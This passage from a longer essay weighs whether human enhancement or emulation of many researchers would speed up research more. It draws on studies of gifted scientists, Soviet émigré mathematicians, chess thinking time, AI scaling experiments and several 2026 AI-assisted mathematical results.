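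The steady rise across the range counts against the idea that ability stops mattering, but it gives no evidence of a leap to new kinds of insight. Evidence of a leap would be a problem that people above some level of ability solve and people below it do not, however long they work. The Olympiad and SMPY studies followed people who each had roughly one career's worth of time, so they cannot show whether a lower scorer would have made the same discoveries given a thousand years.

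These studies are most useful for predicting what moderate enhancement would do. With today's polygenic scores, 10 SDs of selection should produce people who average about +3.3 SDs, well inside the range that SMPY covers. A large group of such people would probably include many good scientists, a few outstanding ones, and a great many doctors, lawyers and executives.

There is no data on people at +7 SD. *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* describes a group with IQs above 170, or about +4.7 SD, whom psychologists had identified by giving college entrance tests to young adolescents. This is near the limit of what anyone has measured, and +7 SD is more than 2 SDs beyond it. Between those two levels, the benefits of ability might keep growing at the same rate, level off, or grow much faster. A trend among people between +2 and +5 SD is compatible with all three.

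## What happened when fields gained or lost researchers

Studies of gifted teenagers and Olympiad contestants track individuals, but both proposals would add many unusually able researchers to a field at once. Nobody has done this deliberately and measured the result. However, politics and early deaths have suddenly added able researchers to some fields and removed them from others, and economists have used these events to estimate what such researchers contribute.

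### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, including the physicist and future Nobel laureate Max Born. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research. Fabian Waldinger used these uneven losses in *Peer effects in science* (2012) to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. Losing colleagues from their own university made no detectable difference to their output, even when those colleagues were among the best in the field.

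Losing a co-author did make scientists less productive. An earlier version of the study, *Peer effects in science* (2009), found that losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The quality of professors also affected their students. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that PhD students in mathematics were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal when the quality of their faculty was one standard deviation higher.

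Very able people therefore seem to help their collaborators and students, but not colleagues who only work nearby. So enhanced researchers would contribute mainly through their own work and through the few collaborators and students they each had time for. Emulation has an advantage here, because copies of one outstanding supervisor could teach a thousand students.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10% of scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted. Losing 10% of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Good scientists were evidently much harder to replace than laboratories. But the dismissals reduced both the number of scientists and their average quality, so we can't tell from this comparison which of those two losses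 mattered more.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for adding many able researchers to a field at once. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and developed their own specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Those 336 published about 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the average American mathematician.

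Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched the Soviet specialities. Those with the most overlap had the most to learn from the newcomers, but they faced the most competition, and their output fell. An American whose work fully matched the Soviet pattern published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work was unrelated, a loss of about a third of the average output. Americans with a lot of overlap also became less likely to write a very highly cited paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing.

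To estimate the effect on American mathematics as a whole, Borjas and Doran used each group's record before 1992 to predict what it would have published afterwards:

| Papers per year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
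| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote. The results for the longer period up to 2008 are less clear. The émigrés published about 430 papers a year, and the total was 284 above the prediction, with a standard error of about 170. That is compatible with no gain, but also with nearly all of the émigrés' papers being additional.

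The main reason for the crowding was probably a shortage of jobs. American departments that granted PhDs had 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so hiring an émigré usually meant not hiring an American. This limit need not apply to alignment. Emulations would not need university posts, and anyone who raised a generation of enhanced researchers would presumably pay them too.

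A shortage of attention would be harder to fix. Borjas and Doran note that new work only becomes part of a field if the field's leading researchers take time to absorb it. They found larger losses in countries whose mathematicians competed for space in international journals, and in countries that received many émigrés. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans found a similar problem in citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish more papers each year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new ideas rarely displace them. Two thousand emulations would give everyone far more to read than a hundred enhanced people would.

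Paper counts don't capture everything the émigrés brought. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, whose colleagues at home had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis told the *New York Times* that together they would be able to solve it. He needed someone who knew different mathematics, and a higher IQ or another 20 years of his own time might not have helped. A hundred copies of Diaconis would have been stuck too, at least until some of them studied something else.

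### After a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, found that after a star scientist died early, the quality-adjusted output of their collaborators fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest for collaborators who worked on similar ideas and depended less on whether they worked nearby, which fits the German results.

But the rest of the field may benefit when a leading researcher dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared about 3,000 narrow research areas where these scientists had worked to 31,000 similar areas where the eminent scientist had survived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the area, and everyone else published 8.6% more.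 Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, while the number of their little-cited papers hardly changed.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the area before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas and mostly didn't cite the star. The stars probably hadn't kept them out deliberately, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel and only three had edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was larger for the more eminent half of the stars, at about 13% compared with 4% for the others.

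This is a concern for emulation in particular, because operators would probably copy the field's most respected researchers. The copies would stay active for decades of subjective time and greatly outnumber everyone else, so they might discourage more newcomers than a single living star would. Enhanced people would arrive as newcomers, which should help at first, although they could later become intimidating stars themselves.

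The study does not show that fields are better off without their best people. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their extra papers in the star's area partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also compare the newcomers only with the star's last years, and they think most stars did their fields a lot of good over their careers. They caution against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

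### More researchers for the same progress

Most fields gain researchers gradually, and many have grown greatly over the past half-century. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues examined what the extra researchers achieved. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found research productivity declining everywhere else they looked. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes their figure that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady.

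Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers. A transistor count that doubles every two years grows about a millionfold in forty years, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than one did in 1971 but raises the count by a much smaller percentage. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so part of the 18-fold rise in that estimate reflects more expensive equipment.

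Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues challenged the broader conclusion in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They linked American firms to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. The relationship between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable, and growth had slowed for reasons unrelated to patenting. This makes the figures for the whole economy weaker evidence about ideas, though a patent can cover a trivial improvement. It weakens the chip example less, because Bloom and colleagues measured technical progress there directly. The decline in researchers' average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimated would also account for part of the fall in research productivity.

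Even if ideas are getting harder to find, we can't tell from that trend whether a field needs more researchers or abler ones. Suppose a typical problem in chip design took one engineer a year in 1971 and takes 18 engineers a year now. Perhaps today's problems are 18 times as long, and any good engineer could solve one in 18 years. Or perhaps only one engineer in 18 can solve them, and companies hire 18 to be fairly sure of getting that one. Spending would be the same in both cases, but 18 copies of any good engineer would be enough only in the first. In the second, copies of the wrong engineer would achieve nothing, and a single abler engineer could solve the problem.

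The economist Benjamin Jones offers another explanation, the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, each new researcher has to learn more before contributing, and then knows a smaller part of the whole. If this is the main cause, both proposals would help. Enhanced people should learn faster, and an emulated researcher would have to learn the material only once, since operators could then copy it.

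The chip industry also gives some direct support for adding researchers. It kept up its pace of improvement for decades by hiring more people and spending more money, without needing engineers smarter than any before them. But it had a clear goal and could measure its progress every year. Extra researchers are less certain to help in a field where people still disagree about what a solution would look like.

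### Ideas that occur to several people

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently thought of natural selection. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that such cases are the norm in science. If several people are likely to reach the same idea at about the same time, the idea does not depend on any one person.

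Merton still thought ability mattered. He described a genius as someone who makes, alone, discoveries that would otherwise have taken many other scientists. His example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other people. On this view, replacing Kelvin would have taken a large number of scientists, but they could have done it. However, some of the 30 were as eminent as Kelvin. Shared discoveries are also, by definition, ones that someone else could make, so they aren't evidence about ideas that only Kelvin had, or that nobody had.

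A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many ideas go undiscovered. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 shared discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The psychologist Dean Simonton noticed that such counts look roughly like the result of chance. Suppose every idea that is ready for discovery has the same average number of discoverers, *m*, and the actual number varies randomly around it (a Poisson distribution). The ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two should then be *m* ÷ 3. Since 51 ÷ 179 is 0.285, *m* is about 0.85. On that assumption, 43% of the ideas that are ready have no discoverer, 36% have one and 21% have two or more. Ten times as many researchers would raise *m* to 8.5 and leave only about 1 idea in 5,000 undiscovered.

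Merton's counts suggest that some ideas are much easier to find than others, which weakens this argument for having more researchers. If all ideas were equally easy to find, with *m* at 0.85, only about two discoveries on the list should have five or more discoverers, but 17 do. Some ideas must therefore be much easier than average. Others could be much harder, and those would make up most of what remains undiscovered. Adding researchers would then mostly lead to more people finding the easy ideas, which is one cause of a low λ.

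### Many attempts or better ones

Simonton also proposed the equal-odds rule, under which scientists who publish more have more successes but, on average, no higher a success rate per paper. A scientist who writes one important paper in every fifty would need to write about five hundred to have ten. Taken literally, the rule favours emulation, because copies running at high speed could make far more attempts than any living person.

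The rule holds only on average, though, so two people with the same output can have very different success rates. Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues separated these differences from luck in a 2016 paper in *Science*, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. In their model, the number of citations a paper receives within ten years is *Q* × *p*, where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper, and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays about the same throughout a career.

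This favors emulation in one respect, because a copy would keep the original's *Q*, and with it the same chance of a great paper, for as long as it worked. However, quality declined with age in the biomedical study by Yu, Marschke and colleagues, which is evidence against a stable *Q*. If *Q* is stable, more years of practice wouldn't raise it. Enhancement might, but nobody has tested this, and *Q* probably reflects reputation and access to good laboratories as well as ability.

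We can use the model to calculate how many ordinary papers match one by a researcher with a higher *Q*. In Sinatra and colleagues' data on physicists, luck follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and one standard deviation of luck multiplies a paper's citations by about 2.7. Suppose one researcher has an ordinary *Q* and another has a *Q* three times as high, which would put the second in roughly the top 1% of those physicists.

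| Citations, compared with the median ordinary paper | Chance per paper, ordinary *Q* | Chance per paper, triple *Q* | Ordinary papers needed to match one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 times | 14% | 50% | 4 |
| At least 10 times | 1.1% | 11% | 11 |
| At least 30 times | 0.03% | 1.1% | 32 |
| At least 100 times | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 110 |

The same advantage in *Q* matters more as the target becomes rarer. Forty ordinary papers will match ten from the better researcher if moderately good papers are enough, but it takes over a thousand to match them if the goal is a paper with a hundred times the usual impact.

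A hundred enhanced people with triple *Q* would put in as many researcher-years as twenty emulations at five times human speed, but would have more successes at every level in the table. Emulations running on all the world's AI chips would write a hundred times as many papers as the enhanced group. They would produce many more results up to 30 times the median, about as many at 100 times, and fewer of anything rarer.

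The result depends heavily on how much enhancement would raise *Q* and how luck is distributed. The calculation assumes enhancement would triple *Q*, but Olympiad contestants with perfect scores received only about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as those with average scores. If luck is heavy-tailed, with results twice as good always a quarter as common, tripling *Q* makes success nine times as likely however rare the target. Publishing a hundred times as many papers would then produce more successes than tripling *Q* at every level. Citation data can't settle which distribution fits best at the extreme because too few papers are that successful. With either distribution, the calculation treats every paper as an independent draw, which overstates the advantage of a thousand copies of one person.

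### Small teams and large ones

A field that gains researchers also has to decide how to group them. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They used a disruption index, which is high if later papers cite a work without citing the earlier papers it drew on, and low if they cite both. Small teams scored higher and drew on older, less popular ideas. Large teams more often developed recent ideas that were already well known. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so a preference for small teams among original people doesn't fully explain it.

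A 2025 re-examination by Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli showed that the index falls automatically as papers cite more references, even if the work is no less original. After they corrected for this, larger teams had only a very small disadvantage, and beyond about eight authors disruption rose slightly with team size. The earlier result is therefore a poor reason to expect a large workforce to be unoriginal.

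Even if small teams have an advantage, two thousand emulations could work in pairs. But every small team in these studies consisted of people with different training and ideas about what to try, and two copies of the same researcher may not work like two different people.

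## Comparisons of skill, time and numbers in chess and in AI systems

Political upheavals and early deaths usually changed several things about a field at once, such as how many researchers it had, how good they were and what they knew. Skill, thinking time and numbers are easier to vary separately in chess and in AI systems. The results are also easy to score by who wins the game or whether the answer is right.

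### What thinking time is worth in chess

Chess organisations rate players on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo designed, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% over many games, counting a draw as half a win. A strong club player is rated about 2000, and the best players in the world are around 2800.

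In 1996 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon estimated how much thinking time affects chess performance, using exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. This left him roughly a sixth of the usual time for each game. He performed about 100 points below his normal rating, which was still better than almost any other living player.

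If a sixfold change in time is worth 100 points, each doubling is worth about 39. We can extend this rule to ask how much faster a weaker player would have to think to match a stronger one:

| Gap in rating | Stronger player's expected score | Speed that would close the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 points | 64% | 6 times |
| 200 points | 76% | 36 times |
| 400 points | 91% | 1,300 times |
| 800 points | 99% | 1.7 million times |

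An emulated grandmaster running at five times human speed would gain about 90 points and score roughly 63% against the original. This advantage is much smaller than the 800-point gap between a strong club player and a champion. The rule comes from one player, Kasparov, when he had less time than usual, so the lower rows are guesses. If extra time beyond the normal allowance is worth less than the time Kasparov lost, the speeds needed would be even higher.

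Weaker players do not seem to gain more from extra time than stronger ones. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) compared games at different time limits on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Ratings predicted the winner less well in faster games, so when both players get more time, the stronger one benefits at least as much. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud about difficult positions, and found that experts and weaker players both improved on the first move they had considered. Neither study gives a separate figure in rating points for weak players, but the results suggest that they are unlikely to catch up by thinking longer.

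Strong chess players keep much of their advantage when they have little time to think. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. Strong players recognise good moves quickly because they have seen thousands of similar positions.

Players learn most of that recognition, which limits the comparison with enhancement. A 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table also covers only the time a player spends on a game. An emulated club player with a century of subjective time could spend it studying, which might improve their play far more than thinking longer about each move.

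Chess computers show the same trade-off between judgement and speed on a larger scale. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a 1,000-game match. Its better judgement about which moves to examine more than made up for searching a thousand times more slowly. But it acquired that judgement by playing 44 million games against itself.

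### One champion against a crowd

In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against the World team, which anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, and Microsoft's gaming site played whichever move got the most votes. The voters could use chess programs, which were then roughly as strong as the best humans. According to The Week in Chess, a few young experts such as Irina Krush and Etienne Bacrot dominated the analysis and forced Kasparov to work very hard. But the voters ignored the best advice at a key moment, and Kasparov won after four months. He admitted afterwards that he had been reading the team's public discussions.

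Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played a similar game in 2025 and drew. Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025) reported that everyone had expected him to win easily. The starting position was randomised, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The World team again voted on each move. Chess.com, which hosted the game, forbids computer help, but it could hardly supervise everyone who voted.

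TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes over six weeks. The game lasted 32 moves, so the average move drew about 16,000 votes, or one for every nine people who had signed up. On the fifth move, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and that move came within 700 votes of winning. After that the team became better organised. Carlsen said they had played "very, very sound chess" but had not chosen the most enterprising moves. On move 12 they surprised him with a move that he first thought was a mistake and only later realised was good.

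These two games can't show whether crowds have improved, because the champion, the starting position and the rules on computers all changed. The result of a single game is also mostly noise. Paul lists three other games in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014 but drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Across all five games, the crowds drew two and lost three.

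If the average voter in 2025 had a rating of 1500, that voter alone should score less than 0.1% against Carlsen. The crowd drew, so it evidently played far above the level of its average member, most likely because most voters followed the coaches and the strongest players on the forum. A workforce made up of copies of one researcher could not improve in this way, because it would have no better members to follow. If the crowd had consisted of copies of a voter who liked the losing fifth move, that move would have received all of the votes instead of 35%.

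### A better model or more attempts

AI developers can get better answers by using more computing power to train a model, which makes it more capable, or by using more when it answers a question. When it answers, they can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best one. Better training is the closest counterpart to human enhancement, longer reasoning to the speed of emulated minds, and more attempts to their number.

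Andy Jones made an early measurement of the trade between training and search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained many programs to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and varied how much training they got and how far they searched before each move. A program with ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a program that searches five times as much needs only about a quarter of the training to play equally well. More training could not, however, reduce the search below one position.

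The simplest way to use more computing power with a language model is repeated sampling, in which the model tries the same problem many times with some randomness in its answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this on a set of real software bugs in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). An open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The weaker system overtook the stronger one by making more attempts, with automated tests to identify those that worked.

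Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained the shape of such curves in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On any one problem, the chance of at least one success rises quickly towards certainty with more attempts. But the problems in a test differ greatly in how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Suppose a model's chance per attempt is 10% on one problem, 0.1% on a second and 0.001% on a third. With 100 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has about a 10% chance of solving the second. It needs 10,000 attempts for the same chance on the third. Progress on the whole test is therefore slow and steady, because each large increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve only a few more of the hardest problems.

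This fits the view of research as search, but it doesn't rule out thresholds. The most direct test compares a model before and after extra training. Yue, Chen and colleagues did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. The extra training had mostly made the models more likely to use methods they could already find occasionally. A model that instead learned from a stronger model's worked answers could solve problems it had not solved before.

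Part of this catching up may be luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their lead by this measure.

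Longer training may also add abilities that extra attempts cannot supply. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. A skill threshold would produce this pattern, but so would the original model having a tiny chance of success.

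### Longer reasoning and larger teams

Models can also spend extra computing power on one long attempt, which is closer to making a mind faster. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried a simple version of this in *s1* (2025). Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems, and then levelled off. When they did this too many times, the model began to repeat itself, much as Vinge expected a fixed mind to become like a repeating tape loop over thousands of years.

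Developers have trained newer models to reason usefully for much longer, which makes extra time more valuable, but this improvement comes from a change in the model. Extra time can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues gave models tasks such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. On some of these tasks, models became less accurate the longer they reasoned because they grew more distracted by irrelevant information.

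Teams of agents, meaning AI models that can use tools and send each other messages, add numbers in a more organised way than repeated sampling does. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent gave parts of a search to several others. It outperformed a single agent by 90% on the company's internal test. The system did best on questions such as finding all the board members of a long list of companies, where each agent can take a few companies. Anthropic also compared numbers with quality. On a web-search test, moving to the next version of its Sonnet model helped more than doubling the number of tokens that the older version could use. (A token is a unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.)

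*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and organisation. On financial analysis, which can be divided into separate questions and worked on in parallel, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a serial planning task, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70%. The teams used much of their computing budget on messages, which left less for reasoning. Using a team also added little or nothing once a single agent could already do about 45% of a task.

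These teams all had only a few agents, so their results can't establish the limit on parallel work that Trammell describes. They do show that adding agents can worsen performance even in small teams, if the work has to be done in order.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team of agents on one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. The agents proved that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

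OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. It also gave them some easier problems, including a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

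That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work, compared with about 5,000 agent-hours for the Euler problem. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A person talking at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to say that much. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

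OpenAI changed three things in the same week, so the run's success may not be due to numbers alone. It increased the number of agents, switched them to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and gave them a proof they had not had at the start. Even the first version of the model was new, and OpenAI had launched the effort partly because the model's performance had jumped. Nobody can tell from this run whether 10,000 copies of an older model would have failed, or whether 100 copies of the new one would have succeeded in a few more weeks.

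### Where the method came from

The 10,000 agents built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had worked on for several years while few others pursued it. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair built solutions in an infinite series of layers, each well behaved by itself. The mathematician Terence Tao (Tao, 2026) describes how the slower waves in such a solution amplify small, fast ones until these take over, and the process repeats at a smaller scale. By 2023 the pair had produced a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed an outside force that was too rough to count for the prize. Someone still had to find a way to keep the force smooth.

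Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately, took that step for the Euler equations on 15 August, with a great deal of help from AI models. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster believes the rumours that reached OpenAI were about this work. He was suspicious when he heard that the company's proof also used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says he is not accusing anyone, and has asked for an independent investigation.

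OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It said at first that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI also says the agents did not need a tip to try a smooth force. The official problem can be settled in four ways, two of which allow such a force, and the company says it assigned groups of agents to all four, which is something a large workforce does well.

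The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for the comparison than for who deserves the credit. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the published work from Madrid. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their colleague Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites. So even if nothing leaked from Buckmaster's drafts, people had supplied the general approach and the agents completed it. Completing it was hard, since the Madrid pair had not managed to do so.

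Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is also evidence that the missing step did not require 10,000 agents. Two people with several AI models got from a rough force to a smooth one for the Euler equations, though not for the full Navier–Stokes equations. In November, again with heavy use of AI, they obtained blowup results for both sets of equations with no outside force, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A third mathematician, Matei Coiculescu, also worked on the Euler result.

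OpenAI's Euler proof is better evidence that AI systems can find an approach of their own. It needed no outside force, so it went beyond what Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved by then, and OpenAI says the two proofs differ significantly. But nearly 100 agents worked on it, a hundredth of the number that worked on Navier–Stokes.

### Results that took fewer attempts

Some of the year's other results took far less work. In October an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether any choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2^*n* steps. The new algorithm disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. Computer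 scientists had based many other results on this hypothesis for about 25 years.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The agents on Navier–Stokes produced about 9,000 times as much text in total. Each wrote roughly 13 million tokens on average, about as much as the whole search for the 3-SAT algorithm. Speaking 14 million tokens aloud would take a person about seven months of full-time work.

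Many able people had worked on 3-SAT for far longer than seven months, which suggests that the model had an advantage other than extra time, such as wider knowledge or a better sense of what to try. However, most computer scientists believed the hypothesis, so few may have seriously tried to disprove it. The 14 million tokens also cover only the successful search, and a company that tries its model on many problems pays for the failures too. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which suggests that models at that level had become able to find the idea, much as Merton argued for human discoveries.

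The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, from July 2026, shows most clearly why a search sometimes needs more than a large number of searchers. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. It states that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample is a map that takes three different points to the same place, so it can't be undone everywhere. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map.

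Tao analysed the map on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Checking it takes one short calculation, but he judged it "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map consists of three polynomials, the largest of which has degree seven. A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have up to 120 coefficients, so three can have up to 360. For the map to work, 1,329 other coefficients that depend on these must all be exactly zero. Even if each of the 360 had to be a whole number between −3 and 12, the range in the actual example, there would be about 10⁴³³ maps to try. Ten thousand agents trying maps at random would still have about 10⁴²⁹ each.

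The right idea makes the search manageable. Tao explains the example by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common, we can still tell which factor is which after a small change to the cubic, so the map can be undone locally. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this construction that can be relabelled as ordinary space, and Tao shows that one type of slice works. He gave this explanation after the discovery, so it does not reveal how Fable found the map. But any successful search must have used some structure of this kind to ignore almost all of the 10⁴³³ possibilities.

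A failed search can also be a poor guide to what more work would achieve. Anthropic describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies checked their ideas against known data, reviewed each other's work and improved a related bound, but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions together used 31 million tokens. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis followed in November 2026.

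### Better models, more copies and checkable answers

Better models seem to account for more of the 2026 results than larger numbers of copies do. Companies could already run thousands of copies of their models in 2025, but the big results came after they had trained stronger ones. The 3-SAT algorithm took little more text than one mathematician might produce in a year, and the Jacobian counterexample could not have come from unguided trial and error. The Navier–Stokes result is the best evidence for the value of more copies, but the agents also used a new model and a strategy that people had worked out. These results are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because companies announce their successes and seldom publish how many copies of an older model failed at the same problem.

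The comparison with people is loose too. A new AI model may differ from the last one in knowledge, stamina and reasoning at once, and nobody can convert that difference into standard deviations of human ability. Even a single copy has been trained on far more mathematics than any researcher has read, while copies of a living alignment researcher would start with only what that person had read.

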